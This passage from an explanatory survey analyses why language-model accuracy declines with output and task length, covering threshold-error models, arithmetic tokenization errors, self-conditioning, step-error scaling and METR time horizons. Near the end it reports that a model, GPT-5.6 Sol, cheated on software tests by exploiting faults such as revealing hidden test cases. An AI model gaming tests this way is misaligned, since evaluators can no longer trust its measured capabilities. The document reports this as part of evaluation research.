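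Raju and Netrapalli's explanation starts from attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. At each step of these tasks, the model should use only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. They assume that the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, each of which adds a small error to the internal vector from which the model picks its next token. In a short task, the total error is small enough that the correct token is still the closest match to this vector. In a long task, the total error can cross a threshold τ, and the model then picks a wrong token.

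For each problem, only the largest error during the answer counts. Raju and Netrapalli split it into q independent components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2c^{2\alpha}$, where c is the task length. The answer is correct if the sum of the squared components stays below τ². This gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\int_0^{x} t^{q/2-1}e^{-t}\,dt, \qquad x = \frac{q}{2rc^{2\alpha}}, \qquad r = \frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

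Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter q represents the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The parameter r represents the noise, measured as the average squared error at length 1 divided by the squared threshold. In the rejected formula, r was instead an error probability.

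The exponent α describes how the small errors combine. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel and α is ½. If they all push the same way, α is 1, which is the value Raju and Netrapalli chose. For q = 2 and α = 1 the formula reduces to

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

With r = 0.0001, this model gets practically every answer right at length 30, 63% at length 100 and 11% at length 300.

For very long tasks x is small, so $e^{-t}$ is close to 1 over the whole range of the integral. The integral is then about $x^{q/2}/(q/2)$, and because x is proportional to $c^{-2\alpha}$, we get

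$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2+1)}\left(\frac{q}{2r}\right)^{q/2} c^{-\alpha q}$$

Accuracy thus falls as a power of length, $c^{-\alpha q}$. The paper's main text gives $c^{-2\alpha q}$, but the expansion in its appendix gives $c^{-\alpha q}$. With q = 2 and α = 1, doubling the length of a very long task divides the success rate by four.

Each entry in the table is $1/\sqrt{r}$ for the fitted r, the length at which the average squared error reaches the squared threshold. The fitted q is in brackets. Accuracy at these lengths is between 55% and 73%, depending on q.

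| Task | Unit of length | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List reversal | entries | 61 (4.2) | 66 (4.2) | 141 (1.8) |
| Repeated multiply-and-add | steps | 102 (13.9) | 45 (2.8) | 132 (1.0) |
| Non-adjacent entries | entries | 88 (11.1) | 51 (4.2) | 82 (13.6) |
| Tower of Hanoi | moves | 62 (3.2) | 34 (3.4) | 115 (3.0) |
| Plain addition | digits | 16 (1.5) | 16 (2.3) | formula fails |
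| Addition by algorithm | digits | 24 (3.5) | 32 (3.1) | 21 (0.6) |
| Binary addition | bits | 11 (9.5) | 15 (5.2) | 14 (8.1) |
| Multiplication by 7869 | digits | 7 (2.5) | 8 (5.5) | 11 (4.8) |

The Tower of Hanoi result is especially useful because the puzzle always has ten disks and only the number of requested moves changes. In most of the other tasks, the question gets longer along with the answer, so either could cause the decline in accuracy. Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi follows the same kind of curve even though only the answer gets longer.

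With α = 1, accuracy in the formula depends on r and c only through $rc^2$. If larger models have a smaller r and the same q, a longer task shifts the scaling curve to the right without changing its shape, as in the basic theory. But to keep the same accuracy when the task doubles in length, r must fall to a quarter, whereas under $p^L$ the token loss must halve. It is doubtful that q stays the same, since on list reversal it is 4.2 for Flash and 1.8 for Pro. Three models are also too few to establish a scaling curve.

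### The failure on addition, and tagged digits

On plain addition, the formula fits Flash and DeepSeek R1 but fails completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varies erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for different lengths. One formula with fixed r and q could not fit a mixture of methods.

To check this, they wrote a prompt that avoids the word "addition" and prescribes every step. The model must break both numbers into lists of digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair, handle the carries and reassemble the number. With this prompt, Pro's results follow the formula too. This supports their suspicion that Pro had been switching methods but doesn't prove it, because the experiment shows only that a fixed method gives a regular curve.

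They also used the theory to reduce errors. If a model mixes up digits, labeling each one should help. For multiplication, they told Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, so that 34 becomes 3x + 4 and the power of x marks the digit's place. The length at which the error reaches the threshold rose from about 7 digits to 16, and Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. The new prompt also includes more intermediate steps and a warning to check for omitted digits, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

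### What a good fit leaves open

A formula with two adjustable numbers can follow a falling curve closely without describing its cause. Hou and colleagues fitted four two-parameter laws to each of their curves, and all four did about equally well compared with the exponential. The four estimates of the horizon length typically agreed to within 6%. Hou and colleagues explain the collapse by random interactions between the positions of an answer, which differs from an explanation based on a growing error in attention, but they say the mechanism remains open.

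The data don't determine α in the threshold model either. Averaged over all tasks and models, the fit is equally good for α = ½ and α = 1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the multiply-and-add task, the fit gives q = 1.0 with α = 1 and q = 3.7 with α = ½. A tenfold increase in length would eventually divide accuracy by about 10 under the first fit and by about 70 under the second. These predictions can't be distinguished over the measured range of lengths.

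Raju and Netrapalli prefer α = 1 because it yields small values of q that they can interpret as numbers of competing tokens. Some of the fitted values don't suit that interpretation. In binary addition each digit of the answer has only one wrong alternative, but q is between 5 and 10. For Pro on addition by algorithm it is 0.6, and a model can't go wrong in 0.6 of a direction. (Tokens in the written reasoning might add some alternatives, which could help with the high values but not with the low one.)

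They didn't look for the error vector inside any network. They also sent each problem only once, so they couldn't separate the theories by checking whether the same problems fail again. A problem that fails because its error crosses a fixed threshold should tend to fail again on a second try, whereas if each token has an independent chance of going wrong, the second result doesn't depend on the first.

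Other researchers had interpreted the collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi as a failure of reasoning. In this experiment, the prompt contained a complete recipe for every move, and accuracy still collapsed. The models therefore can't have failed because they didn't find a method, though they may have failed to keep following it.

### Digits, tokens and carries

These studies all measure length in digits, letters or moves, but in the theory, length is the number of tokens. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-rithmetic* that the difference matters. They asked seven systems to add two random numbers and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that worked without code. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

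GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remaining one or two digits in their own token. Numbers with 73, 74 and 75 digits all take 25 tokens, but only the 75-digit number divides evenly into groups of three. Neither the number of digits nor the number of tokens can therefore explain why GPT-5 does better at 75 digits. Adding a digit can make the task easier, which is impossible under $p^L$ with a constant $p$, whether $L$ counts digits or tokens.

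Most of GPT-5's errors are misalignments, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also group digits in threes, most often shift a number by three places, or one token. Gemini and Gemma models, which give each digit its own token, usually shift it by one place. The models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

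The other common error is a mistake on a close carry, where the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Misalignments and close carries together account for 88% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A wrong carry usually changes a digit or two, so it produces a much smaller edit distance than a misalignment, which garbles most of the number.

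Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically of numbers with about 75 digits, and counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first carry error. The counts roughly match the constant-error argument, which assumes a constant, independent error probability at each close carry. The match is especially good for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry, though.

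This test shows that the error rate is roughly constant along answers with a fixed number of close carries. It doesn't show that the rate is the same in sums with 5 close carries as in sums with 30, so it doesn't contradict the steep curves of Hou and colleagues. Close carries also resemble the key tokens of Arbuzov and colleagues, because a few positions account for much of the risk of error. But about a fifth of the columns produce a close carry at any length, so the number of close carries grows in proportion to the number of digits, and they make accuracy decline exponentially.

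*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) distinguishes similar kinds of error in a copying task. A model receives a text of random words and rules for replacing some of them. A program checks whether the model lost its place, applied a rule wrongly or changed a word that no rule covers. For seven models, raising the share of words to replace from its lowest level to 100% multiplied the odds of losing the place by a factor of 100 to several trillion, so length alone is a poor measure of how hard such a text is. Kutomanov also cites a test by Guo and colleagues in which leading models copied random strings almost perfectly but couldn't reliably copy one repeated character. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another.

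### When the grader tolerates some error

Majumdar studies what happens when grading is more lenient than exact match. He defines sequence fidelity as the probability that the distance between the output and the reference is at most a tolerance η. The distance might be the number of wrong tokens or the number of failed software tests. Exact match is the case η = 0.

The earlier bound for fatal errors, exp(−εL), applies here if ε is the smallest probability, across all steps, that a single token's error exceeds the whole tolerance η. Even a small tolerance can stop the bound from guaranteeing that long outputs fail. If the grader allows three wrong tokens, for example, no single token can exceed the tolerance, so ε is zero. Long outputs can still fail, however, because small errors can add up to more than η.

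Majumdar also states a tighter bound, which multiplies exp(−εL) by a factor below 1 to account for earlier errors. The plain exponential bound holds, but the tighter one, as printed, is too low. With exact-match scoring, an independent error rate of 1% per token and a task in which a wrong token doesn't affect the next ones, a 100-token answer is fully correct 37% of the time, but the printed formula gives a maximum of about 22%.

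His other result starts from information instead of error rates:

$$1 - F \ge \frac{H(Y) - \log(2N_\eta)}{L\log|V|} - R^*$$

F is the fidelity, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the question, and |V| is the vocabulary size. $N_\eta$ is the largest number of possible reference answers that one output can satisfy at once, and R* is the share of the uncertainty that the question resolves. The inequality implies that a model must sometimes fail if the answer requires more information than the question supplies.

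The bound is uninformative for arithmetic because the question determines the answer, so R* is 1, and the fraction before it can't exceed 1. The bound is also weak for ordinary text. With a loss of 2.4 per token and a maximum of 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the fraction is at most about 0.22, so the bound applies only if the prompt removes less than 22% of the uncertainty. It can't explain the collapse in any of the experiments above.

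### Three laws compared at ten times the length

If a model gets 90% of its answers right at 100 tokens, the table shows the accuracy each law predicts at other lengths. The two-rate rows assume that errors occur only at key tokens, and the threshold rows use α = 1.

| Law | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p^L$ | 95% | 90% | 81% | 35% |
| Two rates, k grows as √n | 93% | 90% | 86% | 72% |
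| Two rates, k grows as log n | 91% | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Threshold, q = 1 | 99.9% | 90% | 59% | 13% |
| Threshold, q = 2 | 99.99% | 90% | 44% | 2.3% |
| Threshold, q = 4 | over 99.99% | 90% | 25% | 0.07% |

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy at one length and the task is made ten times longer. Under $p^L$, accuracy falls to $0.9^{10}$ = 35%. Under the two-rate model, with $k$ growing as the square root of length, the exponent is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, and accuracy falls to 72%. Under the threshold model with $q = 2$, 90% accuracy means that $1/(rc^2)$ is 2.30. At ten times the length it is 0.023, so accuracy falls to $1 - e^{-0.023}$ = 2.3%.

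The two-rate figures depend heavily on the assumption that ordinary tokens never fail. If k stays at 9 but ordinary tokens cause half the risk at 100 tokens, and their error rate stays the same as the output gets longer, accuracy at 1,000 tokens is 53%. If k is always 9% of the tokens, accuracy is 35%, the same as for $p^L$.

The laws all predict more than 90% at 50 tokens, so a score at that length hardly separates them. At 200 tokens their predictions range from 25% to 89%, and a few hundred problems are easily enough to distinguish them. The repetitive tasks in this section decline like the threshold rows, but nobody has made the same measurement on the kind of prose Arbuzov and colleagues have in mind.

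At still greater lengths, the threshold model predicts a higher success rate than $p^L$, because a power of length eventually falls more slowly than an exponential. With q = 2, the two predictions cross at about 7,400 tokens, where both give a success rate of about 0.04%. A test with 200 problems of that length would usually record no successes.

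## Multi-step tasks: step accuracy, model size and task length

In a long calculation or a programming job, counting steps is more natural than counting tokens. A step might be adding one number to a running total or fixing one bug, and it usually takes many tokens. If a step takes 50 tokens and the model gets each token right 99.98% of the time, the model's step accuracy is 99%.

When only the outcome counts, a model can also recover from mistakes. If it breaks a program, for example, it can read the error message and fix the code. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting harm, and the model can handle tasks about ten times as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can finish mainly to greater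 reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

### Horizon length

If step accuracy p is constant and the model never repairs a mistake, it completes H steps without error with probability $p^H$, as with tokens. Setting this equal to a success level s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At s = 50%, a step accuracy p of 0.99 gives a horizon of 69 steps, 0.995 gives 138 and 0.999 gives 693. Raising p from 0.995 to 0.999, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, makes the horizon about five times as long. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

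Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. For a model's horizon to double five times from one step, its step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. Each gain is smaller than the one before, so a chart of step accuracy seems to level off while the horizon grows 32-fold. A logarithmic chart of the error rate shows no slowdown, because once the error rate is low, each doubling of the horizon requires roughly halving it.

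In the formula, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so the "exponential" growth they describe occurs only if the error rate shrinks exponentially. If the error rate instead falls as a power of model size, the horizon grows as a power of model size too.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

A model can fail a long task because it lacks a plan, lacks knowledge or makes mistakes in carrying out the plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to isolate the third cause by supplying the plan and the knowledge. The prompt provides the knowledge as a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives the plan as one word to look up, adds that word's number to the running total and reports the new total.

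The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model ran 100 sequences and was not allowed to write out its reasoning. All except the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its sequences. If its accuracy were the same on every turn, it would be at most about 95.5% per turn.

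We can infer little about a model's horizon from near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. If a model gets 99 of 100 first turns right, its true step accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 94.6% to 99.97%, which implies a horizon anywhere from about 12 steps to more than 2,000.

Larger models sustained the task for considerably longer, although they had no extra knowledge to use and the first step was already easy for most of them. Sinha and colleagues decided against fitting a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. When they tested the parts of the task separately, looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers both stayed nearly perfect over many turns, while keeping a running total of numbers given directly got slowly worse. The full task, which combines lookup with a running total, was harder than any of these. Estimating the horizon from step accuracy on isolated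 operations would therefore have made it far too long.

Some errors were in the format of the answer rather than the arithmetic. Qwen3-8B was especially prone to writing a whole calculation, such as 39 + 51 = 90, where only the total belonged, and this counted as wrong. Such errors were not the main cause of failure, but they shorten the measured horizon just as wrong sums do.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

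Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of single turns, counting a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its own last total, even when that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the conversation went on. The conversation might have become too long, or the model's earlier mistakes might have led to new ones.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting value, so length alone lowers accuracy. This drop was smaller in larger models and almost absent in three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3). But every model did worse as the history contained more errors, and larger size didn't help. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*.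 They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

This is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the experimenters set the error rate themselves. However, self-conditioning cannot explain the short horizons, because a sequence counts as a failure from the first mistake. The horizon depends only on accuracy after an error-free history, which does improve with size. Self-conditioning matters for tasks in which a model could still recover from a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely.

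Self-conditioning may also matter outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for cases where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that the share of failures resembling self-conditioning was 20% in GAIA, a test for general assistants; 33% in WebShop, which simulates online shopping; and 48% in ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text. These shares are only suggestive, because an agent that cannot do a task will also fail at it repeatedly.

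Hiding old turns from the model reduced the problem, but this only works when the model needs nothing except the latest total. When asked to check their earlier answers, Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of space in their context windows, while Qwen3 models often made mistakes in the checking.

### Thinking, and the 2025 frontier figures

When Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, writing out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained these models to get the right result instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models didn't refer to earlier answers in their reasoning, which suggests that they may have been using a different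 method.

Thinking also allows far more steps in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words and asked for the sum in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle at most six words without written reasoning. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

These results date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four. The horizons are measured at 80% success. If the error rate were constant, the 50% horizons would be about three times as long, and GPT-5 would make roughly one error in 9,800 steps. The exact numbers are uncertain because each length had only 20 to 50 trials. A model that gets 16 of 20 answers right scores 80%, but its true success rate could be anywhere from 57% to 94%. But the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large to be explained by chance.

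### Step error as a power law in model size

Four model sizes are too few to show how step accuracy scales, but Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured it more systematically in *Pixel is All You Need*, using models that have no text tokens. Each model receives a picture of a question and draws a new picture with the next line of working added, which becomes the input for the next step. The team trained five model sizes, from 7.6 to 458 million parameters, each from five random starting points.

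They defined the per-step error as the share of new pictures containing a wrong character when the previous picture was correct. Unlike the turn accuracy of Sinha and colleagues, this is exactly the conditional probability that the chain rule needs. Averaged over arithmetic expressions, four-digit multiplication and factual questions, the error fell from 17.4% in the smallest model to 6.4% at 130 million parameters. A power law fitted to the first four sizes gave

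$$\text{per-step error} = 49.6 \times N^{-0.360}$$

This predicts an error of 3.81% at 458 million parameters, and the largest model's measured error was 3.74%. The two agree within 2% partly by luck, because the 90% interval for the relative error runs from −26% to +23%. For a separate set of models that traced curves, the exponent was 0.340 and the measured error was 8% above the prediction.

If every step had the average error, the 50% horizon would be about 3.6 steps in the smallest model and 18 in the largest. A 60-fold increase in size would make the horizon five times as long. For an exponent of 0.36, the threshold-shift formula implies that doubling the horizon takes about seven times as many parameters. The tasks differ in difficulty, so these horizons are only a rough guide to any one task.

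### Why written steps can lower a threshold

Chu and colleagues also trained models to answer directly, drawing the final answer in a single picture. They compared the two kinds of model, which had the same architecture and training budget, on 1,024 three-step word problems. In each problem, someone starts with a number of objects and then gains, loses, multiplies or halves them.

| Parameters | Steps written out | Direct answer |
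|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 33 million | 47.8% | 1.1% |
| 130 million | 78.6% | 1.2% |

Written steps helped even the smallest model, which solved about 38 problems with them and 5 without. This made it seven times as likely to succeed, a difference that looks small only on a linear scale. Chu and colleagues nevertheless say that the benefit emerges with scale, and that writing steps helps only once a model can carry out each one reliably.

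Three equally hard steps would need accuracies of about 33%, 78% and 92% to produce the left-hand column. On the log(−log) plot, the slope is about −1.0 between the first two sizes and −0.8 between the last two, so this isn't accelerated emergence in the sense of Hu and colleagues. The rise is still much faster than an exponent of 0.36 would suggest, since with that exponent and the same starting score, the largest model would have solved only about 31% of the problems. Chu and colleagues fitted the 0.36 law on other tasks and trained those models for longer, so the two results needn't agree. But multiplying three step accuracies can't explain the difference, so the steps themselves must have improved faster on the word problems.

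Longer answers need larger models only if the added tokens are as hard as the old ones, so writing out steps can still help if it makes the tokens easier to predict. Suppose a direct answer has two tokens, which the model gets right with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. It succeeds 10% of the time. If the model instead writes 60 tokens of working and answer, and gets each right with probability 0.995, it succeeds 74% of the time. The output is 30 times as long, but the sum of the token losses falls from 2.30 to 0.30.

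In this example, written steps help only if the model gets each of the 60 tokens right more than 96.2% of the time. A smaller model with 95% accuracy per token would succeed less than 5% of the time, so it would do better to guess directly if it still had a 10% chance of being right. Writing steps can therefore lower the threshold for a high score and still hurt the weakest models.

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential operations it can carry out before it has to write something. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can read that result and start the next operation from there, which makes the written tokens easier to produce. Wei and colleagues had suspected that a task with many sequential operations might need more layers, and a model can write out the steps instead of adding layers.

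Extra computation alone doesn't bring the same benefit as written reasoning. Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote over many direct answers from a Gemma3 model, using about as many tokens as written reasoning would, and accuracy improved only slightly. In a related test, models couldn't multiply even two 2 × 2 matrices without written reasoning, but could multiply much longer chains with it.

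More training didn't close the gap either. Chu and colleagues set a task in which the model works out a small sum, counts the dots in three regions and paints the region whose count matches. A 130-million-parameter model that wrote its steps solved 98.1% of these problems, while a direct-answer model of the same size solved 31.1% after four times as much training. When the team trained a model on arithmetic expressions with reinforcement learning, the model began to divide the work into smaller steps, and the average number of pictures rose from 3.36 to 4.01.

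In the word problems, the grader checks for the same final number in both columns of the table, so the lower threshold comes from a change in how the model computes the answer, not in how the grader scores it. A scaling curve that combines models with and without written reasoning will mix the effect of this change with the effect of size.

### METR's time horizons and the half-life argument

Real projects rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a research organization in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, therefore measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Its original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model makes about eight attempts at each task, and METR then fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time:

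$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take humans a time t, β sets how steeply that rate falls, and h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans two hours, though the model itself may not work for two hours.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. If a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate is

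$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is $p^L$ with length measured in minutes instead of tokens, and h is now a half-life. A model that can do one day's work may therefore be unable to do two, because a 50% chance of completing each day's work gives only a 25% chance of completing both.

The half-life curve implies a fixed ratio between horizons at different success levels. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord found that the half-life curve fit about as well as METR's, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. Later models were further from the predicted ratio. The table includes METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite and its figures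 for GPT-5 as reported in the forum posts *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon barely changed. If Opus 4.5 had a constant failure rate with a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, it would succeed on 94% of 27-minute tasks. METR's curve puts its success rate at 80%, which means about three times as many failures as the constant rate predicts.

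By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant rate. He relied on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the curve

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^\kappa}$$

where c is a time scale. With κ = 1, this is the half-life curve. With κ below 1, the failure rate declines as tasks get longer. Hamilton found κ of about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for humans. A κ of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. The ratio for Opus 4.5 would need a κ of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to that for other models, which puzzled Ord.

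Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's puts the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, at one-twentieth of METR's estimate. Anyone who needs 99% reliability therefore can't put much confidence in either estimate.

### Mixed difficulty or a changing failure rate

Success fell faster than $p^L$ in the experiments on letters and digits, which lengthened a single task. METR compares different tasks, which may explain why its failure rate declines instead. Two jobs that each take a human an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Average success then declines more gently than an exponential, as it does with questions of unequal difficulty, even if each job has a constant failure rate.

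Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and a simple calculation shows that it can account for the ratios. The calculation uses a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, to describe how failure rates per minute vary across tasks. A standard deviation equal to the mean gives a ratio of 0.25 between the two horizons, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A standard deviation of 1.4 times the mean gives 0.19, close to GPT-5's ratio, and one of twice the mean gives 0.10, close to Opus 4.5's. The ratios alone are therefore no evidence that the failure rate changes within a task, though the calculation doesn't prove that difficulty varies this much.

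Failures unrelated to length would have a similar effect. For example, if one attempt in ten fails because of a faulty test, the half-life curve gives a ratio of 0.20 instead of 0.32.

Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves more generally that, when β is 1 or less, METR's curve can result from failure rates that rise, stay constant or, if β is below 1, decline within each task, depending on how difficulty varies. No amount of data on average success can distinguish these cases, but repeated attempts at the same task can, under certain assumptions. If a task has a constant failure rate, the chance that two independent attempts both succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds on a task twice as long. If the failure rate rises during the task, requiring both attempts to succeed is equivalent to less than doubling its length.

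In METR's data, requiring two successes was equivalent to lengthening the task by a factor of about 1.3 for the median leading model on the original suite, and 1.4 on the newer one. A constant failure rate predicts a factor of 2. Estimates from attempts in separate batches suggested a rising failure rate for all five leading models on the original suite and three of the five on the newer one. But when Zhao used only tasks with human times measured in actual attempts, the result was inconclusive for all ten models.

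Nguyen and Fithian (2026), whom Zhao cites, found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. This supports mixed difficulty, but it is weaker evidence that failure rates rise within a task, because Zhao's method assumes that difficulty varies equally among short and long tasks. Even if that assumption holds, difficulty for a model might grow faster than human time does. METR never tests the same task at several lengths, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

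### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

The newest measurements reveal less about the shape of the curve because the suite has too few tasks long enough to test the latest models. METR (2026) introduced an expanded version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, and its new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

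METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating, and METR considers none of the values reliable. In June, METR reported that the model had exploited faults in the tests, for instance to reveal hidden test cases, more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

In November, METR published new capability evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. Judgment is also harder than coding to describe as a chain of steps that are each right or wrong.

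METR's charts show models by release date, not size, and successive models also differ in training and tools, so the charts are not scaling curves. But a growing horizon has a similar effect on a test whose tasks are all the same length. The table compares the half-life curve with METR's curve at β = 0.585, the value that gives Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09.

| 50% horizon divided by task length | Half-life curve | METR's curve, β = 0.585 |
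|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.4% | 23% |
| 1/4 | 6% | 31% |
| 1/2 | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 60% |
| 4 | 84% | 69% |

Three doublings of the horizon raise the score from almost zero to 50% if success has a constant half-life in task length, but only from 23% to 50% with the flatter curve, which would not look emergent. If the curve is flatter because the tasks vary in difficulty, a test of long tasks will show a sudden rise only if the tasks are also about equally hard for the model.

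## Training checkpoints: locating and comparing the points where scores rise

When a curve covers only eight model sizes, as GPT-3's does, most of a rise in scores can fall between two points. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, provide points in between. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens while training three models on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, which gave them nearly 200 points.

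The basic theory also applies to a single training run if the token loss falls as a power of the number of training tokens. Doubling the answer length then multiplies the number of tokens needed to reach a given score by $2^{1/a}$, so the score reaches 50% later in the run for long answers than for short ones.

We can learn little about the effect of size from one model's checkpoints, because the number of parameters never changes. If a model still fails at its last checkpoint, it may need more training or a larger network. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers that added numbers perfectly at the lengths they were trained on but failed on longer ones, however wide the layer was. Such a model's scores on longer numbers would stay flat across checkpoints, so we couldn't learn from them that more layers would help.

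A checkpoint also differs from a finished model that has seen the same amount of text. Developers gradually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, to its minimum at the planned end of training. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't had that final phase. For this reason, Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with its own schedule. All checkpoints of a run also share one random starting point and one order of training data, so using 200 of them doesn't reduce the risk that the run itself was unusual.

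### Four rules for where a curve rises

BIG-bench's emergence score and the curvature of the log(−log) line measure how abrupt a rise is. To compare the timing of two rises, researchers need a rule that assigns each curve a position. Four are in use:

- an absolute threshold: the first checkpoint at which the score passes a fixed level, such as 50%
- a relative threshold: the first checkpoint at which the score reaches a given share, such as half, of the model's final or best score
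- the steepest step: the largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints
- the area under the curve: the average score over the run, with a larger average counting as earlier learning

Suppose one model has these scores on two tasks, in per cent:

| Training tokens (billions) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2 | 10 | 52 | 70 | 85 | 96 |
| Task B | 12 | 33 | 42 | 46 | 52 | 60 |

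With a 50% threshold, the model learns A at 300 billion tokens and B at 500 billion. If the threshold is half of the final score instead, B's threshold drops to 30%, which the model reaches at 200 billion tokens. A's threshold is 48%, which the model still reaches at 300 billion, so B now comes first. Ranking by the steepest step also puts B first, but ranking by the area under the curve puts A first, with an average score of 53% against 42% for B.

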